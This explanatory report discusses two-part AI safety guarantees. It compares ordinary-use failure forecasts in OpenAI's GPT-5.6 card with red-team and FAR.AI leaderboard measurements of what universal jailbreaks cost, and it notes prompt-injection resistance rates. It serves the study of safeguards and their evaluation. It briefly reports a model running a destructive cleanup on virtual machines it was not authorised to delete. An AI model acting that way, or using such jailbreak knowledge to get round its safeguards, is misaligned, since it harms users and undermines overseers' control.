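# Separate AI safety guarantees for ordinary users and for attackers

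## What a two-part guarantee says

Some developers describe the safety of an AI model with a two-part guarantee. The first part is the ordinary-use rate, the share of interactions in normal traffic in which the model does something it should not. The second is the cost to break, the time, money or skill that a stated kind of attacker needs to get past the protections around the model. Both ideas are older than AI. Engineers have long rated machines by how often they fail, and people who judge ciphers have compared the cost of reading a secret message with what the message is worth to a thief. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to build a theory of measurement on that informal comparison in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. A large language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, needs both figures because anybody can send it requests in plain language,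 so the same model gets questions about tax codes and about nerve agents.

The Government Digital Service, the team behind the British government's website GOV.UK, has to make decisions using this kind of information. It runs GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits or visas from the site's published guidance. The current version runs on Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, so the team is an integrator, an organisation that builds a product on another company's model. According to the team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version in a first pilot, and 641 people put 2,670 questions to a version inside the GOV.UK app in a second. The app version then opened to everyone, and more than 7,800 people had used it by its official launch in May 2026, according to the team's *Answers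 in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Such a team needs to know how often someone asking about childcare will get a harmful answer from the model it buys, and how much effort it would take someone to make the government's chatbot produce something vile. Before the first pilot, the team told its users that a typical user was "highly unlikely" to see harmful output, but that it could not totally prevent deliberate misuse (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). This statement covers both parts of a two-part guarantee but gives no numbers.

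### The working vocabulary

A team that wants to defend its decision to launch can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and the scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account. If the developer changes who can reach the model, it has to redo the argument. The paper also leaves out companies that build products on someone else's model, so they have to work out their own version without a finished method to follow. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written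 for the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, concede that they cannot yet write full and correct safety cases.

Safeguards are measures that stop misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives its hypothetical developer a typical set: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), identity checks, account bans, and rapid repair of newly found weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets past safeguards, such as one that makes a public help service write abuse. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works across most harmful requests in a field, though the threshold varies. Clymer and colleagues require the same answers that unrestricted access would give, while the research organisation FAR.AI requires success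 on more than 75% of requests in at least one field. A red team is the people or programs a developer uses to find such methods before attackers do.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cost to break. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures apply to one attacker model, meaning one set of assumptions about the attacker's skill, budget, access and methods. The attacker in these tests searches a fixed toolkit at random and never adapts to the model's replies. A more skilled attacker might pay less, while a less skilled one would pay more or give up.

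Breaking a safeguard does not by itself cause harm, so researchers also measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with what that person could do without it. If an amateur had one chance in 10,000 of making a working weapon unaided and three in 10,000 with a model's help (invented figures), the uplift would be two in 10,000. Clymer and colleagues calculate uplift for a population of would-be attackers by subtracting the risk that existed already from the risk with the safeguarded assistant on the market. Hazardous uplift is uplift towards large-scale harm, such as a weapon of mass destruction or a major cyberattack.

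The term "assume-guarantee contract" comes from engineering projects in which different teams design the parts of a machine at the same time. Such a contract has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the component delivers G". Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) gave these contracts a mathematical foundation for such projects in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*. Under the standard test, given in the later work *Pacti* (2023), a component meets its contract if it delivers G in every environment that satisfies A. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a program that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the program pays refunds only within the authorised limit.

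If the policy service sends wrong data and the program overpays, the program has not broken its contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a state as satisfying a contract when either the guarantee holds or the state lies outside the assumption. A supplier therefore owes nothing once the assumption fails, so buyers of models would benefit from reading the assumption before the guarantee.

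### Two contracts in symbols

Put in this form, a two-part guarantee is a pair of contracts with different assumptions. The ordinary-use contract reads:

If requests X come from population P, then Pr(X ends in failure) ≤ r.

The attacker contract reads:

An attacker who fits the attacker model M spends an effort E ≥ C up to the first break.

P might be last month's traffic on the provider's own chat service. M might be the "novice" of Clymer and colleagues, a person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. If a well-funded professional team gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, that is a problem, but it doesn't violate a guarantee written for the novice.

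The effort needed to break in varies from one attacker to the next, so testing can't show that every attacker must spend some fixed minimum. Littlewood and colleagues treated this effort, E, as a random quantity and defined a security function, R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e. A more realistic attacker contract then requires R(C) ≥ 1 − δ for some small δ, meaning that at most a share δ of the attackers who fit M break in with effort C or less. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses similar contracts for AI agents, in which the guarantee holds with probability p whenever the assumption holds. Combining several such contracts requires additional rules.

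"Failure" needs to be defined as carefully as P and M, because r depends on the definition. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and 90% of answers pass, so one in ten fails. The rate would presumably be far lower if only harmful output counted as failure.

### Why one average cannot do both jobs

It is tempting to fold the attackers into the traffic and publish one overall rate. Suppose that ordinary users meet a failure once in 10,000 requests, and that one request in a million comes from an attacker who always succeeds. The overall rate is

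0.999999 × 0.0001 + 0.000001 × 1 ≈ 0.000101,

or 1.01 failures per 10,000 requests. Without the attacker it was 1.00. In a million requests there are about a hundred ordinary failures and one successful attack, and the attack might be the only one of the 101 that matters.

A monitoring team would not notice the difference either. The number of ordinary failures in a million requests varies by chance by about ten either way, so one more would be undetectable. Even a team that knew the ordinary rate exactly would need about 400 million requests before the attacker's contribution equaled two standard deviations of the chance variation. If the provider then halved the ordinary failures, the average would drop to 0.51 per 10,000, but the attacker would still succeed every time.

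The same calculation also limits the failure rate within a single group, but the limit is weak for small groups, which is awkward for integrators. If a group sends a share s of all requests and the overall rate is at most r, the rate within that group can be as high as r/s. If r is one in 10,000, a help service that accounts for one in a thousand of the provider's requests can conclude only that its own users' failure rate is at most 10%. If a group sends fewer than one request in 10,000, every one of its requests could fail without breaking the guarantee. A tax helpline probably sees fewer harmful answers than a general chatbot does, but the guarantee doesn't show this, so the integrator has to supply its own evidence.

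Littlewood and colleagues arrived at a similar separation thirty years before chat assistants, by asking what should replace time as a measure in security. Engineers count a machine's failures per hour or per demand because it wears out or hits a bad input as it runs. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach, so Littlewood's group proposed measuring effort instead, a blend of money, elapsed time, experience and ability. They also concluded that nobody could model accidental and intentional breaches as a single process without knowing how much effort attackers will spend over time, which integrators and providers seldom know.

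### Why providers do not promise a worst-case rate

A provider can forecast r, as OpenAI has done for GPT-5.6, because it can sample ordinary requests in the proportions in which they arrive. It can't promise in the same way that at most a small share of attacks will succeed, because attackers choose their inputs, and assigning probabilities to those choices requires a model of the attacker. If a single input works and an attacker knows it, the attacker can send that one and succeed every time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines the worst case by whether any input leads to a bad output, however rare that input might be in normal traffic. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines worst-case risk as the highest risk over a family of admissible attacks, which someone has to specify before the risk can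 be calculated.

The family is hard to write down. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all possible attacks in advance, even in principle, because attackers sometimes invent new ones. A reliability engineer can often assume a fixed mix of inputs, but attackers learn as they go and drop what has failed, so their mix keeps shifting.

During GOV.UK Chat's two pilots there were 508 jailbreak attempts, about one for every 52 questions, and the safeguards stopped all of them. This record doesn't show that they would stop a persistent attacker. If the attempts had been independent tries by identical people, the usual statistical rule would put the success rate per try below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. An attacker with a 0.6% chance on each try would still have about a 95% chance of getting through within 500 tries. Real attackers learn from each failure, so assuming independence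 probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports tests in which an adversary with repeated attempts could break through about half of protections.

Testing alone also can't support a promise of "at least C", because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A lower bound requires a proof or an assumption. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a related problem, in which randomness inside a defence makes a bad input harder to find without removing it. Clymer and colleagues get their lower bound by assuming that red team members are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, competitively resourced and well motivated. If that holds, novices will find it even harder to do what the red team found hard. The assumption is reasonable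 and can be checked, but it fails for any attacker better than the red team.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is easier to support than a rate, since a developer can run the same attacks on both models. But it gives an integrator little to rely on, because it sets neither M nor C.

### The people between the two contracts

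Neither part of the guarantee describes well the curious user who finds a jailbreak on a forum and tries it to see what happens. This person doesn't behave like population P, and spends far less than C because someone else has already paid to find the jailbreak. Littlewood and colleagues listed pure curiosity among attackers' motives, and noted that some weaknesses, once found, allow many further breaches with little effort, so breaches come in clusters. Their E covers only the first breach through a given weakness. If a jailbreak costs $278 to find and a hundred people use it, the cost is $2.78 per person on average.

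Copying a published jailbreak does not always work. Timm and colleagues found many techniques in published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, but they expected word-for-word copies to do worse because providers patch the widely shared ones. An integrator's exposure then depends on how long a published jailbreak works before the provider patches it, and on how many people try it in that time. Neither r nor C measures either quantity. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer who updates its models every 24 hours and keeps re-estimating the risk after release, since the pool of adversaries grows. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give a jailbreak posted to social media as an example of when a response team would consult the safety case to check whether the existing safeguards still suffice.

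If a provider treats curious users as part of the traffic, and so already inside P, its guarantee holds only until the traffic changes. Suppose a jailbreak spreads over a weekend, one request in a thousand now carries it, and it succeeds half the time. The failure rate rises from 1 per 10,000 to about 6 per 10,000, although the model hasn't changed. A provider that measured r the month before could correctly say that its assumption about the traffic no longer held. Few of these users want a weapon, but a screenshot of a government help service's assistant recommending tax evasion would still damage the service. The 508 attempts in the pilots suggest that people do try, although the published count doesn't separate out those made from idle curiosity.

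The Government Digital Service and every other integrator still face two questions. The first is whether a company that builds on a model can base its own safety case on r and C, when the provider measured r on other people's requests and estimated C against attackers it chose. The second is whether r and C still limit serious harm when only attackers seek that harm, because the ordinary-use rate for it is then close to zero however weak the safeguards are.

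## OpenAI's GPT-5.6: a forecast failure rate and a record of successful attacks

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a family of three models called GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna cost less to run. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the release, describes the tests OpenAI ran on the models and the risks it found. The card is probably the fullest published example of both parts of a two-part guarantee, although OpenAI doesn't use that name. It contains a forecast of how often Sol will break content rules in everyday conversations and, about seventy pages later, an account of how outside testers got past the safeguards.

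### Forecasting failures from old conversations

The forecast comes from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and removes the model's last answer from each. Sol then writes a new last answer, and an automatic labeller marks whether that answer breaks one of OpenAI's content policies. The forecast rate is

r = (new answers marked as violations) / (all new answers).

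For harassment, r was about 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a service handling a million turns a day would produce about 86 violations a day, or one every 17 minutes.

OpenAI ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5, so that any quirks of the method would affect both models equally. On average, the two models broke the rules about equally often. Only two categories changed by more than OpenAI would expect from noise. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for the number of categories it compared. On average, such a test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories, so one of the two changes could easily be chance.

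To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the forecast rates with those in its actual answers. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so half of the categories had errors at least that large, and the rarer categories had larger errors. If the harassment forecast is off by at most that factor, the true rate is between 7.2 and 10.3 violations per 100,000 turns.

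This check shows that the method can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use. Comparing an old forecast with what happened after launch would be more telling. OpenAI had made a forecast for GPT-5.5 but couldn't compare it fairly with later traffic because it had since changed its simulation method. However, it says its separate research found forecasts "highly correlated" with real outcomes.

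The labeller is another source of error, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If it wrongly marked five harmless answers in every 100,000 (an invented figure), more than half of the 8.6 violations per 100,000 would be false alarms. The conversations also differ slightly from real use of Sol, because each user was replying to GPT-5.5, and an earlier answer from Sol might have led the conversation elsewhere. However, r counts what the model writes before OpenAI's filters act on it, so users probably see fewer than 86 violations in a million turns.

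### Whose conversations they were

OpenAI sampled only ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data for improving its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. Integrators send requests to the model through an API, a connection between two programs, rather than through ChatGPT, so the sample includes none of their users' conversations. The rule that a group's failure rate can't exceed r/s applies only to groups whose requests OpenAI counted. For an integrator s is zero, so the forecast sets no limit on the failure rate.

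The forecast could still be a fair guide if an integrator's users behaved like ChatGPT users, but it's hard to say whether they do. People who write to a benefits helpline probably ask for less fiction and role-play, which would give the model fewer occasions for offensive output. But they might be angrier, because some have just lost a payment. The integrator also adds its own instructions and documents to each request, which can make failures more or less likely.

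OpenAI ran a second simulation on coding work by its own staff. In it, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although the rate stayed low. In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI advises against reading these results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because staff and customers use the model differently. For the same reason, the forecast for ChatGPT may not hold for an integrator's product.

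The better option for an integrator is to run a deployment simulation on its own records, which requires old conversations, access to the new model and a labeller. However, an integrator may have too few conversations to measure rare violations. GOV.UK Chat's two pilots produced 26,508 questions in total. If a model broke the harassment policy at OpenAI's forecast rate, a simulation on all of those questions would find about 2.3 violations on average, with a 10% chance of finding none. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way would require around 100 violations, or about 1.2 million turns.

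Realistic simulation is harder still for products that let the model act on other systems, because it has to imitate those systems too. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools in its coding simulation. A judge model compared each simulated session with the real one and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, against the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

### Hard benchmarks and later cards

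The same card contains much higher failure rates, which are easy to confuse with the forecast. On a set of tests called Production Benchmarks, Sol answered acceptably in 98.2% of the conversations about hate and harassment and in 70.8% of those about gore. The 1.8% failure rate for hate and harassment is about 200 times the harassment forecast, though the forecast category doesn't include hate. OpenAI built these tests from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. They're useful for comparing models, but an integrator that quoted 1.8% as its expected failure rate would be giving a figure that is far too high.

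A model can do worse on a hard benchmark without doing worse in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests of an updated Sol, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT on 6 August, four weeks after the July card. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated Sol kept to the rules in 90.1% of its answers, against 96.7% for the model it replaced. When OpenAI tried the new model on live traffic, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the difference.

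The August update contains no new deployment simulation, so the figure of 8.6 describes a version of Sol that OpenAI kept only for its coding tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks inside OpenAI, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The card has no matching forecast for ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), does not list one among its content-safety tests. An integrator that moved from Sol to Astra would have had a newer and probably safer model, but no harassment rate to cite for it.

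### Resisting every attempt

OpenAI ran the jailbreak test in the GPT-5.6 card on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen conversations and provide much of the protection in the finished product, so the test measures only how well the model itself refuses. The simulated attackers use strategies from OpenAI's red-team exercises, probing the model over several messages and adapting to its replies.

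The result is a "worst-case defender success rate", which depends on the attacker's budget. In the Astra card, OpenAI counts the model as successful against a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This rate is close to the security function R(e) of Littlewood and colleagues, with effort measured in attempts instead of money or hours.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the model's success rate would be

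D(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, the model would withstand one attempt 99% of the time, ten attempts 90% of the time and a hundred attempts 37% of the time. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly. If half of the harmful requests in the test can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the average for a single attempt is still 1%, but D(100) is about 57%, because repeated attempts don't help on half of the requests. An integrator therefore can't tell from a single-attempt figure how well the model will withstand a persistent attacker, and OpenAI is right to publish a whole curve.

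Scores at high numbers of attempts also depend on the program that grades the answers. If the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in a thousand as harmful, a flawless model would still score only about 90% at a hundred attempts. OpenAI expects more variance at high budgets for this reason and calls the results "directional rather than definitive". Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking on this test, so any protection GPT-5.6 gained over its predecessor must have come mostly from the layers around the model.

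The number of attempts doesn't measure the time or money an attack takes either. A hundred attempts might take a person a week or a program a few minutes. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a dollar price for breaking Sol, but OpenAI doesn't convert its attempt counts to dollars.

Astra did better than earlier models on the same kind of test, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. On a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Comparisons like these can overstate the newer model's advantage. For one fixed set of attacks in the Astra card, OpenAI used prompts designed to beat its earlier models, and says their lower scores are expected. An attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data wrote half of these prompts, to test how well Astra's robustness generalises.

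The improvement didn't continue in the next release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes the company as having seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both new models. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. An integrator can't assume that a provider's newer model will be harder to break, and would have to check again at every upgrade.

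### Searching for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI tested the complete product mainly by looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that can succeed on many prohibited requests. OpenAI worries less about isolated failures because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak at each step, the effort required would grow exponentially.

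OpenAI reports that its conversation monitor caught 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test set, and 94.8% of those in biology. If its misses in cybersecurity were independent, an attacker who needed ten forbidden answers in a row would get all ten about once in 13 million tries. With a universal jailbreak, the misses would not be independent, because a method that hides the first request from the monitor will probably hide the tenth as well.

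OpenAI spent more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for such jailbreaks, the equivalent of running a single A100 chip for eighty years. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first round. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to 0%.

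The 0% applies only to that one attack. The 700,000 hours are the length of OpenAI's whole search. OpenAI doesn't report the time until the first success, so the figure doesn't measure how much effort a break takes. It is useful evidence that OpenAI searched hard with the methods it had, but it doesn't establish how long somebody with other methods would need.

Four private red-team organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them read the monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message, which ordinary attackers can't do. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the launch.

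The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards over several rounds. OpenAI gave it the same inside view and the exact wording of the policies that the monitor enforces. In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, some of which let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced them and worked to block them, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

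AISI had earlier needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't give the hours for each round on GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't tell whether Sol was harder to break than its predecessor, or whether each round of repairs made the next jailbreak take longer. Knowing the latter would be especially useful to an integrator. If the time had grown from six hours to sixty over the rounds, the repairs would be working. If it had stayed at six, OpenAI would only be blocking attacks testers had already shown it.

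These results come from expert attackers who could see inside the defences. Outside attackers can't, so they should take longer, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer. If losing that view made the same experts ten times slower, an attack that took six hours would take sixty, or about a week and a half of full-time work. OpenAI's list of worrying attackers includes cybercrime operations and "mid-tier nation states", some of which could probably spare a skilled person for that long. A novice might never manage it alone, but could use a jailbreak that someone else had published.

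OpenAI reports AISI's successful attacks in cybersecurity only. It gives no AISI result on biological weapons, so an integrator can't infer that the biology safeguards withstood AISI. AISI's more recent *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) doesn't fill the gap. It reports tests of both models and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled, which measure what an attacker would gain by breaking the safeguards but not how much effort that would take.

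### What an integrator can write

For ordinary use, an integrator that builds on the July version of Sol can state that OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns of text conversation in ChatGPT, before filtering, and that the method's median error is a factor of 1.2. This is reasonable evidence that the model rarely abuses people without provocation, but the integrator still needs its own simulation or a closely watched pilot to get evidence about its own users. The forecast also counts only violations of OpenAI's content policies, so it leaves out a polite answer that gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, which may be a more damaging failure for a government helpline.

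It is sensible to assume that a skilled team of attackers can get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, perhaps within days, so the rest of the safety case has to work even if those safeguards fail. This is manageable for an assistant that only answers questions from published guidance, because a successful attacker gets an embarrassing screenshot and no private data. A company that lets the model run commands on its customers' computers has much more to protect, and it would need limits on those commands that the model cannot bypass.

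Attackers can also plant instructions in the web pages or email that an assistant reads, which is called prompt injection. The user is an ordinary one, so the attack arrives as part of normal traffic. Sol resisted 91.0% of OpenAI's injection tests for search and function calls. In newer tests on the Astra card, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, though these results are not comparable with the 91.0% figure. The newer rate is an average per query, so if Astra read a planted page of that kind for a thousand users, it would follow the attacker's instructions about twice.

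Large-scale harm needs a separate argument because its rate in ordinary use is close to zero in any case. An integrator can argue that its product adds little to an attacker's ability to cause such harm, because the attacker could use the same model in ChatGPT. That argument holds only if the product is no easier to misuse than ChatGPT.

The integrator has some control over this. OpenAI gives vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer restrictions, and an integrator with such access would need to keep it from the general public. OpenAI also restricts or bans accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, but all of an integrator's users may reach the model through one account. OpenAI therefore lets companies attach a safety identifier to each request so that it can trace misuse to one person. If the integrator leaves the identifier out, OpenAI will have more trouble singling out an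 attacker among the integrator's customers and might have to restrict all of them.

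## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure in dollars what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak a model. OpenAI's figures don't give integrators that cost, because they count attempts in its jailbreak tests and GPU-hours in its automated searches. In mid-July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It published the results two weeks later as the AI Security Leaderboard.

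### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

FAR.AI's toolkit contains 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. Nobody could test them all, so Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced red-team member chose by hand. They left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a model's replies and are often stronger but cost more to run. They plan to add these later.

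FAR.AI tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, then ran those still left on the full 72. An attack that clears the 75% threshold on the full set counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first screen loses few of these, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

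Grading errors probably hide more jailbreaks. Three automatic graders judge whether an answer gives practical help, stays on the subject and contains enough of the harmful information. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In biology the graders missed a third of the harmful answers. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's threshold for counting it. They can't be spread quite evenly, because ten of the hand-chosen attacks did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the graders' errors make every model look somewhat safer than it is, and they matter most in biology.

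### Several prices for one search

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

The average cost is the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Grok's average of $58 across 63 jailbreaks implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total. FAR.AI also calculated averages for single domains, and Grok's lowest was $24, for cyberattacks. A single domain's average can be lower than the overall average because FAR.AI counts a jailbreak that works in several domains only once in the total.

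FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it is universal in just one domain, and FAR.AI found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

An attacker needs one jailbreak, and doesn't care how many others exist. If the 63 were all small variations on one idea, they would be harder to stumble on than 63 unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues therefore worked out a second price, for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. In simplified notation, their formula is

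cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × d.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass a quick screen of eight requests. A candidate that passes is then tested on 103 requests, the number FAR.AI calculated the attacker would need to confirm that it is reliable. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The factor d corrects for near-duplicates and equals 1 when the working attacks have nothing in common.

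Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, 50 of 1,000 pass both tests, and d is 2 (all invented figures). Testing one candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $1.75. The attacker would need to test 20 candidates, which the correction doubles to 40, for a total of $70.

By this formula, a cyberattack jailbreak for Grok costs $206 instead of $24. An attacker who skips the quick screen and runs the full test on every candidate would pay $954. The attacks, model and domain are the same in all three cases, but the highest price is about forty times the lowest. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the leaderboard is much better evidence about which model is harder to break than about what a break costs.

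All three prices leave out a lot. The price of an attempt covers only the model's input and output text, at the provider's listed rates. It doesn't include the attacker's time, the work of building the toolkit or the accounts that a provider might ban. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker who already has its tools, and measure how hard an attack is to find rather than its market price. The market price could be higher, because most buyers don't have the tools, or lower, because a seller can sell the same jailbreak many times.

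The price also doesn't measure how much a jailbreak helps the attacker. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much uplift they gave. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system gives separate scores for the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. FAR.AI's price mostly reflects ease of discovery.

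### What a failed search proves

FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so it had no average to calculate. A failed search is still evidence. If a share p of all the attacks in the pool worked, the chance that 1,000 independent random draws would all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so that is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. In general, the limit after n failures is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

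The limit still allows for many working jailbreaks. If one attack in a thousand worked, a pool of 100 million would contain 100,000 working jailbreaks, and a random search of 1,000 would miss them all about 37% of the time. The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool. The 500 hand-chosen attacks failed too, but one person chose them, so the rule doesn't cover attacks another expert might choose.

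FAR.AI converted the limit into dollars by setting W, the expected number of successes, to three in its formula, although the search had found none. The result is $14,200. A search ten times as long that also failed would have produced a floor about ten times as high, with no change in the safeguards. FAR.AI gives the same figure for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which it found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology. Grok and Claude have equal figures in biology because the search failed on both, which doesn't show that they protect it equally well. The graders' misses in biology may have contributed to those failures.

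FAR.AI describes the $14,200 figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average. At a success rate of 0.3%, one in ten random attackers would find a jailbreak within 35 tries, at a cost of about $1,500. Littlewood's security function R(e) is the chance that a system withstands an attacker who spends e. The failed search supports an R of about 90% at $1,500, but only about 37% at $14,200. An integrator that wants to know the least that nine in ten such attackers would have to spend should use $1,500.

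### One model, several costs to break

Having an expert choose the attacks made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the hand-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Timm and colleagues found that the expert did best in the same domains where random search did well, and concluded that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

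That conclusion holds for an expert who has to choose from the toolkit in advance. AISI's experts, who adapted their attacks and could see inside the defences, often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity. Five days after the leaderboard's launch, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledged a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

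GPT-5.5 shows the same contrast. FAR.AI's attacks found no universal jailbreak for it, while AISI found one after six hours. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour (an invented rate), six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for models on which it found no universal jailbreak. Both measurements are valid because they cover different attackers. FAR.AI ran a random search with a fixed toolkit, while AISI used a skilled team that learns as it goes. Someone who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing until the provider fixes the weakness.

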